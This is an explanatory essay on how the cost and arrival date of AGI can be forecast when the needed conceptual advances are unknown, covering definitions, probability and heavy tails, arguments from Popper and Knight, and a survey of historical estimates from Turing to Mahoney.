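# Forecasting the cost and timeline of AGI when the required conceptual advances are unknown

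## What is being estimated, and what is unknown?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people do. Definitions vary, and there is no agreed test for it. Since 1950, people have forecast when AGI will arrive, and sometimes what it will cost, usually without knowing which ideas it would require. Many writers call such a missing idea a breakthrough, but "conceptual advance" is more exact. It means a new idea or method that a goal requires and that more money, labour or computing power spent on known methods would not replace.

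Some critics conclude that nobody can forecast AGI at all. That dispute can't progress until it is clear what is being forecast.

### Four quantities

People tend to confuse the cost of one training run, the cost of developing the first AGI, the cost of automating most work, and the date AGI arrives.

A training run is the computation in which a cluster of chips adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model handles its training data well. Its cost is the easiest of the four to estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) counts the part of the hardware's price that the run uses up, plus energy; a fuller version also includes experiments and research staff. Among models that ranked in the top ten for training computation when released, the cost grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that pace, a run becomes ten times as expensive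 in a little over two and a half years.

Development cost is everything that anyone spends on research and engineering up to the first AGI, including salaries, failed experiments and models that are never released. It is much larger than the cost of the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examines three companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which the final training runs of its released models took only 9.6%. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The sample is small and the error bars are wide, but using the cost of final training runs as an estimate of development cost would understate it by a factor of roughly four to ten, even before counting salaries. The second developer to reach AGI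 may also pay far less than the first because, as Denain and Wu point out, a follower can learn from the leader what works and skip much of the exploration.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers and an estimated $5.93 billion or more for training, research and its own use of Claude. R&D World put the total research and development budget for those six months at $9.74 billion. These figures cover only one company for half a year, and the $5.93 billion estimate doesn't separate research from the staff's everyday use of Claude.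 The development cost of the first AGI would also include rivals' spending, even on approaches that failed.

The cost of automating most work is separate from the cost of developing AGI, and most of it comes later. It covers the chips and power to run the system for everybody who wants it, and the work of fitting it into offices and factories. A system could meet the definition of AGI but automate very little because it costs $200 an hour to do a job that a person does for $50. Some of the largest sums in the news combine development and automation costs, because the same machines will serve both researchers and customers. For example, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) gives $417 billion as the computing and infrastructure commitments that Anthropic has made since the end of 2025, under agreements of one to twenty years. Tom's Hardware calculates a total of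 roughly $800 billion.

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI first exists. How far an error in the cost estimate moves that date depends on how fast spending grows. If the field spends a constant $100 billion a year, it will take ten years to cover a cost of $1 trillion and a hundred to cover $10 trillion, so a tenfold error in cost moves the date by ninety years. If spending starts at $100 billion but doubles every year, the field covers $1 trillion during the fourth year and $10 trillion during the seventh, so the same error moves the date by only about three years, though spending can't double for long. Both calculations also assume that spending produces progress at a predictable rate, which may not hold when a conceptual advance is missing.

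### How the definition moves the date

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related concepts. Some require a system to match a typical worker in most professions, while a stricter one requires it to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Others concern only whether AI can do AI research, or whether the economy changes as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution.

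Forecasts of AGI's arrival can depend heavily on how it is defined. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, and the median answer was a 50% chance by 2047. For "full automation of labor", it was a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This must account for some of the 69 years, but it is hard to say how much. They describe high-level machine intelligence both as machines that outperform humans at every task and as systems that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Under the second, weaker description, some of the 69 years is the time needed to get from most professions to all of them. Under the first, stronger description, machines can already do everything in 2047, and the remaining decades are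 either the respondents' guess at how slowly society would put them to work or a sign that the answers depend on the phrasing. Sarma and colleagues note that rephrasing the same definition can shift an estimate by ten to fifteen years.

Sarma and colleagues recommend distinguishing three events: when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also found that people who share a definition, an employer and the same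 data still reach very different conclusions.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Suppose that two forecasters have agreed on the quantity and the definition. They may still be ignorant in quite different ways.

The mildest case is a known step of uncertain cost. Denain and Wu price a training run by counting its floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that serve as the unit of computation:

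$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would cost about $12 million with the most favourable values and about $56 million with the least favourable. The work this step requires is known, and better records would reduce the uncertainty in its cost, which is less than a factor of five.

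A known gap with no known solution is harder to price. Sarma and colleagues cite work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), who scored models on ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, reached 57%, with critical deficits including long-term memory. Researchers could therefore identify and measure the gap without knowing what it would take to close it. More engineering on known methods may be enough, in which case the gap becomes a known step with a price range. Or it may need a conceptual advance, for which there are no established prices.

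The worst kind of gap is an unknown unknown, one that nobody has noticed. No one can give a current example, because naming a gap requires noticing it. Unknown unknowns could also help, since an idea that nobody has had yet might make an expensive step unnecessary.

An old online debate about AGI centred on the difference between not knowing what the required tasks would cost and not knowing what the tasks were. One participant compared AGI to colonising Mars, a daunting job but an engineering one, and thought it might be a century or two away. Another objected that the Mars problem is concrete because a planner can divide it into parts, such as rockets, fuel supply and life support, and work on each, whereas nobody knew how to divide up the problem of AI.

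The first participant replied that AGI might be a matter of assembling thousands or even millions of narrow components, such as one that plays chess, one that walks and one that books flights, until the whole could affect the world as much as a human can. That would make it an engineering problem after all. The sceptic asked whether a thousand cooperating animal species, each with a different ability, would equal a human. The first participant said they would if their cooperation were designed cleverly enough, whether by a team of programmers or by a long process of trial and error.

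This is a large concession, because the list now has thousands of lines that anyone can understand, plus one, "make the parts work together", that may contain the whole difficulty. The debate also predates today's large models. Developers now have a general method, training large networks on growing amounts of computation, and can write down many of its next steps. Researchers still disagree about whether those steps are enough to reach AGI.

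The participant who saw only engineering ahead expected AGI later than the people who thought an insight was missing. This makes sense because engineering on the scale of a Mars colony takes a great deal of money and time whatever happens. A missing insight widens the range of possible costs at both ends, since a small group might find it next year for the price of their salaries, or it might not come for a century.

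### Medians, means and heavy tails

An order-of-magnitude estimate is meant to be accurate only to within about a factor of ten. If the estimate is $1 trillion, the true cost may be anywhere from $100 billion to $10 trillion. Averaging across a range this wide needs some care because the result depends on the scale. The ordinary midpoint is just over $5 trillion, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, is $1 trillion.

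Real cost estimates often have this lopsided shape. Denain and Wu estimate that training MiniMax's Hailuo 02 model cost between $5 million and $51 million (90% interval), with a median of $18 million. That median is much closer to the interval's logarithmic midpoint, $16 million, than to its ordinary midpoint, $28 million.

The truth is as likely to be above the median as below it. The mean is the average, and a few large values can raise it a lot. Suppose five forecasters put the cost of a project at $10 billion, $30 billion, $100 billion, $300 billion and $10,000 billion. The median is $100 billion and the mean is $2,088 billion. Without the last forecaster, the median drops to $65 billion, but the mean drops much further, to $110 billion.

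The wider the range, the further apart the two drift. Suppose that a forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale (a lognormal distribution). Then the mean equals the median multiplied by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the cost. For different widths of the 90% range that gives:

| Top of the 90% range divided by the bottom | Mean divided by median |
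|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | about 6,800 |

So a forecaster who says "$1 trillion, give or take a factor of a hundred", and means it as a 90% range, has a median of $1 trillion and a mean of $50 trillion. Both figures are correct but measure different things, so a report that gives one "expected cost" without saying which it is omits something important.

A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are common enough to dominate the mean or make it infinite. Imagine a project that costs $1 billion with probability 0.9, $10 billion with probability 0.09, $100 billion with probability 0.009, and so on without end. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds $0.9 billion to the mean, so the mean is infinite, even though nine such projects in ten cost $1 billion. If each tenfold rise in cost were instead a hundred times less likely than the one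 before (0.99, then 0.0099, and so on), the mean would be $1.1 billion. No funder spends an infinite amount, so in practice someone stops the project if it becomes too expensive. The mean then depends on where they stop, and a stopped project is left unfinished.

Nobody has built an AGI, so we can't use past projects to determine which of these shapes its cost follows. The shape matters a great deal when adding up the costs of several steps. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of costing $1 billion and a 10% chance of costing $100 billion. The median cost of each step is $1 billion, so the ten medians add up to $10 billion. But the chance that all ten steps cost $1 billion is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The median cost of the whole project is $109 billion, nearly eleven times the sum of the medians.

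The planner in that example knows all ten steps and the correct odds for each. For AGI, some of the known steps have no cost estimate, and there may be other steps that nobody has thought of. Even the known steps don't set a firm minimum for the total cost, because an unforeseen shortcut could make some of them unnecessary.

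## Can an estimate mean anything when the needed discoveries are unknown?

Anyone can write down a figure for the cost of AGI without knowing all the steps needed to build it, or what some of the known steps would cost. Sceptics think such a figure is meaningless, however carefully the forecaster words it. The best case for their view draws on a computer scientist, a philosopher and an economist, though only the computer scientist was writing about AI.

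### The case against

In March 2004, John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, wrote on a slide when he thought we would get human-level AI: "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" (McCarthy, 2004). He was sure that people would eventually achieve it, but he didn't think it would come from computers a thousand times faster, bigger neural networks, or more hand-written facts like those in CYC, a large database of common sense. He thought the field most likely needed fundamental new ideas, and that his own were probably not enough.

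In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) wrote that most AI researchers believed human-level AI requires new fundamental ideas, and that nobody can therefore predict when it will arrive. He mentioned a few dissenters who expected to succeed by writing large numbers of ordinary programs and assembling vast stores of facts. He also believed that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. If he was right, hardware has not been the obstacle since the 1970s, so the falling price of computation gives forecasters little help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

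McCarthy didn't explain why a need for new ideas should rule out a date. The philosopher Karl Popper offered a reason in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which a blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes at length. Popper was arguing against anyone who claimed to have found the laws of historical development. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, that nobody can predict this growth by rational or scientific methods, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second claim, which Popper defended by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. In 1982 he also published what he said was a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its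 own future results by scientific methods.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people can measure a probability and "uncertainty" for cases in which they can't. Anyone can calculate the chance of throwing a six from the make-up of the die, and an insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down by counting fires among similar houses. Both are risks. A manufacturer who wonders whether a larger factory will be profitable faces uncertainty, because the decision is too unusual for there to be a useful group of similar ones. Knight thought it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that the manufacturer's judgement is correct.

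Put together, these ideas give an argument that none of the three men wrote out in full:

1. AGI requires at least one conceptual advance that nobody has made.
2. Nobody can know what an advance consists of before someone makes it.
3. Nobody can date or price an advance without knowing what it consists of.
4. People will develop the first AGI only once, so there is no group of similar cases to count.
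5. A probability that rests on neither a calculation nor a count of similar cases measures nothing.

It follows that a probability for the date or cost of AGI measures nothing. If AGI does still require a conceptual advance, the argument depends mainly on whether being unable to predict the content of a discovery means being unable to predict its date, and on what Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty implies about one-off events.

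### Knowing what and knowing when

We can sometimes estimate when a discovery will come and what it will cost without knowing what it will be. Suppose a burglar faces a lock with 10,000 possible combinations and can try one every ten seconds. Popper's argument applies here, because if the burglar knew the right combination in advance, he would already have found it. But he can be sure of opening the lock within 28 hours, and on average it will take him 14.

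A burglar trying combinations on a lock knows how many there are, how quickly he can try them, and that one of them works. AI researchers have good reason to think that some approach will work, and they have a rough idea of how fast they can run experiments, but nobody knows how many ideas they would have to try. This lack of evidence is the main difficulty in forecasting when AGI will arrive, but it doesn't make the idea of a forecast contradictory. The history of other discoveries might provide some of the missing evidence or none of it, and we can't tell which by logic alone.

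Popper's proof about predictors also doesn't show that if we can't predict the content of a discovery, we can't predict its date. Even if a result rules out guaranteed prediction, a lot of fallible prediction can still be possible. McCarthy made a similar point about the theorems of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, which show that in certain domains no algorithm is guaranteed to solve every problem, even though people solve problems in those domains all the time.

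Popper's argument leaves room for some forecasts, though some of his admirers have claimed more for it than he did. The economic journalist Samuel Brittan wrote, in a line reprinted by the book's publisher, Routledge, that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". Popper's preface explicitly allows predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and it excludes historical prediction only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence events. That limit does little to exempt AGI forecasts, because AGI's arrival depends so heavily on new knowledge. The allowance for conditional predictions is more useful. "If developers spend another $1 trillion on known methods, the remaining gaps will close" is a prediction under a stated condition, and people can find out whether it is true.

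If Popper's argument did extend to costs, it might also rule out too much. A drug company can set a research budget for a molecule its chemists haven't found because it knows roughly how many candidates fail and what each failure costs. The sceptic can reply that AGI has no such record, which may well be true, but that reply relies on Knight's point about similar cases, not on Popper's argument.

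### Probabilities for something that happens once

Popper raised a similar worry about unique events. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, he observed that the most careful study of one developing caterpillar won't help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. A biologist who has watched other caterpillars can predict it easily. The question for AGI is whether anything else is similar enough to it to base a prediction on.

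Knight wrote that there is probably never a case with no basis of comparison at all, a less absolute view than his followers sometimes take. He reasoned that nothing is completely unique, so a loose enough standard of similarity will always yield a group of similar cases. He doubted that a loose group was worth much, though. A manufacturer could look up what proportion of factory extensions succeed, but Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on that figure. He expected the manufacturer to give far more weight to his own opinion of how good his judgement was.

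Knight also thought that people still need probabilities in such cases. He conceded that a man who must bet on the colour of a ball from an urn, knowing only that it contains red balls and black ones, has to act in practice as if the chances were equal. If the man may look into the urn but not count the balls, he can make an estimate, which is better than pure ignorance but not as good as a count. A forecaster of AGI is in roughly this second position. Knight even accepted that for a single decision treated in isolation, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. His distinction mattered because an insurer can pool a thousand houses and turn their fires into a predictable expense, but the arrival of the first AGI is a single event that can't be pooled with others like it.

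So a probability can be a statement about the forecaster's state of knowledge instead of a frequency in the world. The obvious complaint is that a statement about someone's state of mind can't be wrong. But anyone can score it against events. A common method, the Brier score, takes the probability *p* that the forecaster gave, sets *x* to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and computes

$$(p - x)^2$$

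Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who admits ignorance by giving every event a 50% chance scores 0.25 whatever happens. One who gives 70% to many different events averages 0.21 if 70% of them happen, but 0.29 if only half do, which is worse than always giving 50%.

The events need not resemble one another, because the group consists of one person's judgements. Knight also observed that people constantly rely on opinions about their own and others' capacity to judge correctly, and that this capacity is the main thing that makes someone valuable in business. He added that such opinions usually apply to a more or less defined field, which is a serious caveat for AGI. A forecaster can build a record on questions that take a year to settle, but it is uncertain whether that skill carries over to a question that may take fifty years, and few people live long enough to build a record on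 such questions.

### What bets reveal

Another way to test a claim of total ignorance is to offer a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1,000 if somebody builds AGI by the end of next week, and a trusted judge settles disputes. Someone who says the date is completely unknowable will refuse to pay $500 for the ticket, and probably even $50. Refusing at $50 suggests they think the chance is below 5%. They would also refuse to pay $500 for a ticket that pays $1,000 only if the first AGI costs more than a million years of the world's economic output. So they know something about both the date and the cost.

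The bets prove less at moderate odds. Offered a ticket that pays $1,000 if AGI arrives by 2050, the same person might buy only below $100 and sell only above $900. They are consistently putting the probability somewhere between 10% and 90%, and no argument from betting shows that they must be more precise. They may also refuse bets because they dislike gambling or suspect that the other side knows more.

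Real bets about advanced AI are further complicated because the outcome may change what money is worth or whether anyone is there to collect it. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that AI endangers humanity, got around this by having one side pay first. According to a reader's comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Caplan paid $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of the world ending is 50%. The same reader pointed out that this is a bet on catastrophe, which is a stronger claim than saying AGI will exist.

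### Limits on what is possible

Human brains are physical objects that do the work AGI would have to do, so the laws of physics permit something that does it. Forecasters of faster-than-light travel have no comparable evidence. The example of the brain removes one reason for expecting AGI never to arrive, but it doesn't show that engineers can build AGI at a price anyone would pay, or when they might do so.

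Not everyone accepts the step from brains to machines. McCarthy believed that humans could make computers do anything humans can do, but he noted the objections of two philosophers. John Searle considers the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine incoherent, and Hubert Dreyfus considers AI impossible. Dreyfus's objection would affect the forecast if it were correct, but Searle's doesn't, because AGI only needs to do the work, whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent.

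The cost of developing AGI also has a minimum, because it includes past spending. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and Anthropic's research and development in the first half of 2026 together cost nearly $15 billion. The total can't be lower than that, although the remaining cost could be tiny if someone has the right idea next month.

The upper end depends on the date. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. If developers spent 1% of that every year from 2027 to 2100, and output stayed constant, the total would be $74 trillion. Spending $1,000 trillion on AGI by 2100 would therefore require either a much richer world or more than a tenth of world output every year. The upper figure of $74 trillion is about 5,000 times the lower figure of $15 billion. That range is very wide, but it can be calculated from accounting and arithmetic without any knowledge of the missing ideas.

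### Predicting the event but not the year

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue that attacks estimates based on the brain's computing power. In it, he argues that a few facts about the future are predictable even when nearly all the details are unknown. He thinks the arrival of AGI is one of them, though nobody knows the design or who will build it. He refuses to say when it will arrive, noting that people foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons but not that they would come in 1903 and 1945.

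In his account, the timing depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power it would take to build AGI with a given amount of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the first. Progress in knowledge is much harder to quantify, and "we know almost nothing" about how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that says the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were certainly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

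This is a good argument against giving precise dates, but not against giving any dates at all. A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold has reason to spread probability over many years. Yudkowsky says in the same dialogue that when the search for a better model fails, one should put a numerical distribution on one's uncertainty and understand that it describes one's own ignorance. Yet he also calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and worries that any probabilities he gave would be stupider than the intuitions behind them.

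A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that unless forecasters make statements of the form "I expect X by Y", nobody can evaluate their accuracy, and they can hardly learn from events. The reader quoted *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, on forecasts that leave out the time frame. At first everyone has roughly the same period in mind, but memories fade, and people end up arguing about whether the forecaster meant this decade or the next.

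In 2007 McCarthy called the poor play of programs at the board game Go a scandalous weakness that AI research would overcome "sooner or later". He was proved right in 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. But because he gave no date, nobody could have shown the forecast to be wrong before then, and it would have been just as correct if the win had come in 2116.

The reader went too far in adding that intuitions predict nothing until someone turns them into probabilities. People can act sensibly on a hunch they can't put a number on, and Knight thought most business decisions were like that. But other people then have to take the hunch on trust. Yudkowsky hasn't avoided numbers entirely. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological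 Anchors*, Yudkowsky expects AI earlier than she did. If "earlier" means that his median comes before hers, he has committed himself to a better than even chance by 2052, which people will be able to check.

### Meaningless, uninformative or wide

Critics who say that nobody can predict AGI may mean that an estimate is meaningless, because no possible event would count for or against it. They may instead mean that an estimate has a meaning but is uninformative, because accepting it would not change anyone's beliefs. Or they may mean only that its range is wide, which makes it much less informative than people would like.

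McCarthy's "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" could be a list of possibilities or a probability range, depending on what he meant. If it was a list of possibilities, no arrival date could have contradicted it. If he meant a 90% range, with 5% on either side, he was giving a 95% chance that human-level AI would not arrive before 2009. That forecast could be checked, and it would have scored well, since human-level AI did not arrive by then.

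Cotra's forecast is wide but still informative. Besides the 50% chance by 2052, it gave 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100, which leaves a little over 20% for later dates or never. No one could accept these figures and remain certain that transformative AI would come within ten years, or that it would never come.

How informative an estimate is also depends on what the reader already believes. Suppose a reader has spread their belief evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over costs from $1 billion to $100,000 trillion, which is eight orders of magnitude. An estimate that confines the cost to four of those orders of magnitude rules out half of what they thought possible, so they learn as much as they would from a truthful answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. A reader who had already narrowed the cost to the same four orders of magnitude learns nothing.

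An estimate can be more or less informative, but to mean anything it must define the event it predicts precisely enough that people who disagree about everything else can agree on whether it has happened. Such a definition can be hard to write. A commenter in the online discussion of *Broad timelines*, an essay on AI forecasts, objects to milestones such as the point at which AI "could take over from humanity", because people could argue for years about whether it had passed. Another milestone, half of all people becoming permanently unemployable, has the same problem, because it isn't clear how to tell these people from those who are merely unemployed.

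The estimate also needs a spending path, which links the cost to the date. A forecaster who gives only a date can blame any failure on a lack of funds. But a forecast based on a single path no longer applies if spending turns out differently, so giving figures for two or three paths, along with the probability of each, is safer.

An estimate needs an interval with a probability attached. A single year is almost certain to be wrong, and it doesn't show how wrong the forecaster expects to be. In the discussion of the essay *Enough about AI timelines*, one commenter complains that people plan too much around a median year and says a distribution would lead them to more robust plans.

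Finally, the forecaster should say what would count against the estimate. A single event can't refute a probability strictly between 0 and 100%, but it can make the estimate less credible. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 and another gives 30%. If 2040 passes without AGI, the first had given that outcome a 10% chance and the second 70%, so an observer should multiply the odds in favour of the second forecaster by seven. If AGI arrives by then, the observer should multiply the odds in favour of the first by three. For forecasts that run to 2100, it helps to name earlier signs as well, because many of the people who rely on the estimate may not live to see the result.

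This invented estimate meets all of these requirements: "AGI is a system that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people, as judged by a named panel on a published set of jobs. If worldwide spending on AI research and engineering stays between $200 billion and $1 trillion a year, there is an 80% chance that the total development cost will be between $300 billion and $10 trillion, a 10% chance that it will be lower, and a 10% chance that it will be higher. If the total passes $3 trillion and models still can't retain what they learn over months of work, the estimate is probably too low." The estimate may be badly wrong, and its author hasn't named any of the missing ideas, but has said in advance how others could check it.

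## What did earlier estimates of the effort say, and what became of them?

Few real estimates of the effort needed for AGI have been as explicit as the invented example. Most give a number of people, years or dollars, and readers have to infer which ideas the author thought were already known.

### Writing intelligence by hand

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) estimated the work needed to program a computer to play the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that the program would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage. He was writing about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that about sixty people could finish the job in fifty years (about 3,000 person-years), "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

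The result depends heavily on the storage figure. Turing cited estimates of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, but believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. At the same rate, writing 10¹⁵ digits by hand would take sixty million programmers fifty years.

Turing's estimate was for a method he didn't recommend. He preferred to write a simple program like a child's mind and then teach it, which is closer to how developers train models today. He assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as a human child's education, but he also expected experimenters to try a series of child machines before finding a good one. He didn't guess how many, so he gave no overall figure for this approach.

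Cyc, the common-sense database that McCarthy doubted would lead to human-level AI, is the closest thing to a test of the rejected approach. Doug Lenat started the project in 1984. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to spend the next decade building a large store of facts and rules of thumb. They argued that a lack of general knowledge was why programs failed outside their specialities and why attempts at machine learning had failed to scale up. They expected the work to get easier as the store grew, because an editor could add a new fact by copying and altering a similar one.

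Lenat's 1995 article *CYC* put the effort so far at 100 person-years, for about a million handmade axioms. By 2002 the Cyc project had used 600 person-years and $60 million. A later tally gives about 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 30 million assertions. If axioms and assertions are comparable, output rose from about 10,000 per person-year to 15,000, a modest gain for a plan that relied on the work getting easier. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described Cyc as ready for use after 31 years. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos had already called it a catastrophic failure, partly because it couldn't develop on its own.

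Cyc has taken 2,000 person-years of work, two-thirds of Turing's estimate. Its 30 million assertions would fill his billion binary digits if each took up only 33 of them, about four typed characters, so Cyc has almost certainly exceeded his storage estimate. Lenat's team wasn't trying to win the imitation game, so Cyc isn't a fair test of Turing's arithmetic, but it is evidence against the assumption that only labour was missing.

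### Estimates from the field's founders

In 1955, McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a two-month summer workshop on AI for ten men at Dartmouth College. They promised only "a significant advance" on one or more problems, not a solution to AI in one summer. The problems included getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013) argue in *AI prediction case study 1* that the organisers had good reasons for confidence. The organisers had often succeeded by building a simple model of a complex problem and then refining it, and computers were already doing mathematics that few people could do. Nobody yet had reason to suspect that parsing English would be much harder. Armstrong and colleagues still call the predictions very wrong, which seems a little harsh given the modest wording. A commenter on their post objects instead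 that planners of such projects usually fit the estimate to the deadline and budget rather than building it up from the tasks. Two months is roughly the length of a university summer, so the organisers may have based the figure more on the calendar than on the problem.

The mathematician I. J. Good was bolder. In a review of early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Good's 1962 guess that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, at a cost of

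$$\$10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$$

That is about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with a baby's intelligence to cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's intelligence to cost only a little more than that. His predicted date was wrong, and by 1970 he had moved it to about 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was also wrong. His cost estimate looks too low even after inflation. Prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1962, so his upper limit of $5 billion is about $50 billion today. The total OpenAI and Anthropic spending given earlier is nearly a third of that, and worldwide spending since 1962 has very probably exceeded it.

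In 1977, McCarthy jokingly estimated the effort as "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, according to a newspaper-style quotation that Muehlhauser found. This is one of the few early estimates that separate the conceptual advances from the engineering, though only the engineering is given in a unit that can be converted into dollars.

### Prices from people with a design

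Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades on one family of AGI designs, wrote in 2008 that $10 million a year for a decade "would be ample" to find out, with reasonable confidence, whether his OpenCogPrime design was adequate for human-level AGI. He thought $1.5 million a year might produce amazing results within three years if things went well, and that volunteers might even reach the goal with no funding.

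In 2010 he estimated the cost of building an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character with roughly a small child's abilities. The team would have ten AI programmers, five programmers for the underlying software, five people for robotics, five for virtual worlds, and eight managers and support staff. At $130,000 each, the 33 salaries came to $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. Five years would cost $25 million, or as little as $10 million if most of the work moved abroad.

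Goertzel's payroll figure is precise, but he called the five-year timeline a bet. He thought the work might take three to eight years, which would cost $15 million to $40 million, a range of less than a factor of three. The estimate for the training run priced earlier spanned nearly a factor of five, even though every step of that run is known. Goertzel acknowledged that his design still contained several research problems, each the size of a doctoral thesis. He trusted his ability to tell tractable problems from intractable ones, and his budget included no allowance for being wrong about that.

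Yudkowsky (1998) said on a mailing list for futurists that he could build "a transhuman intelligence" for $1 billion to $100 billion, a range another member had recalled as an estimate for a fully automated workforce. He then made fun of the range, comparing it to a builder's promise to finish a basement in two weeks, which always means six months. He added that he might have believed $400 billion, presumably because a less standard number would suggest that someone had calculated it.

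When another member asked how he would do it for $1 billion, Yudkowsky said his figure was pure intuition, based on how many programmers his design would need and for how long. For the low end, he assumed that a self-improving AI would succeed quickly. If it didn't, he would have to work through increasingly sophisticated ways of making people more intelligent, including brain surgery. So his range, which was the same stock guess he had just ridiculed, covered two quite different projects.

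The largest figure comes from Matt Mahoney, who uses data compression to measure how well programs predict text. Around 2018 he estimated that automating all human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, or $1,000 trillion. His experiments suggested that predictive ability grows only with the logarithm of computing time and memory, so each equal gain requires multiplying the resources. His estimate was for several billion human-level intelligences, and he acknowledged that there might be cheaper routes to AGI.

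| Estimate | Target | Effort | Ideas assumed to be in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A program that can play the imitation game | 60 people for 50 years | All of them, leaving only the programming |
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955 | A significant advance on at least one problem | 10 people for 2 months | Formal models that researchers could extend to language and abstraction |
| Good, 1962 | A machine able to design better ones | $50 million to $5 billion | Everything needed after the artificial lizard |
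| Lenat and colleagues, 1985 | A large store of common sense | About a decade | Ways of storing facts and reasoning with them |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | A transhuman intelligence | $1 billion to $100 billion | His own design, or a series of fallbacks |
| Goertzel, 2008 | A verdict on whether his design is adequate | $100 million over 10 years | A complete design |
| Goertzel, 2010 | An AGI toddler | 33 people for 5 years, $25 million | The same design, with thesis-sized gaps |
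| Mahoney, about 2018 | Automation of all human labour | $1 quadrillion | Neural networks, with far more computing power |

### Why the figures differ so much

Mahoney's estimate of a quadrillion dollars is ten million times Goertzel's $100 million, mostly because the two had different targets. Divided among five billion artificial workers, Mahoney's total is $200,000 each, less than a hundredth of the price of Goertzel's artificial toddler. Mahoney was pricing automation, and copying a system usually costs much less than inventing it, so his lower figure per worker doesn't make him more optimistic than Goertzel.

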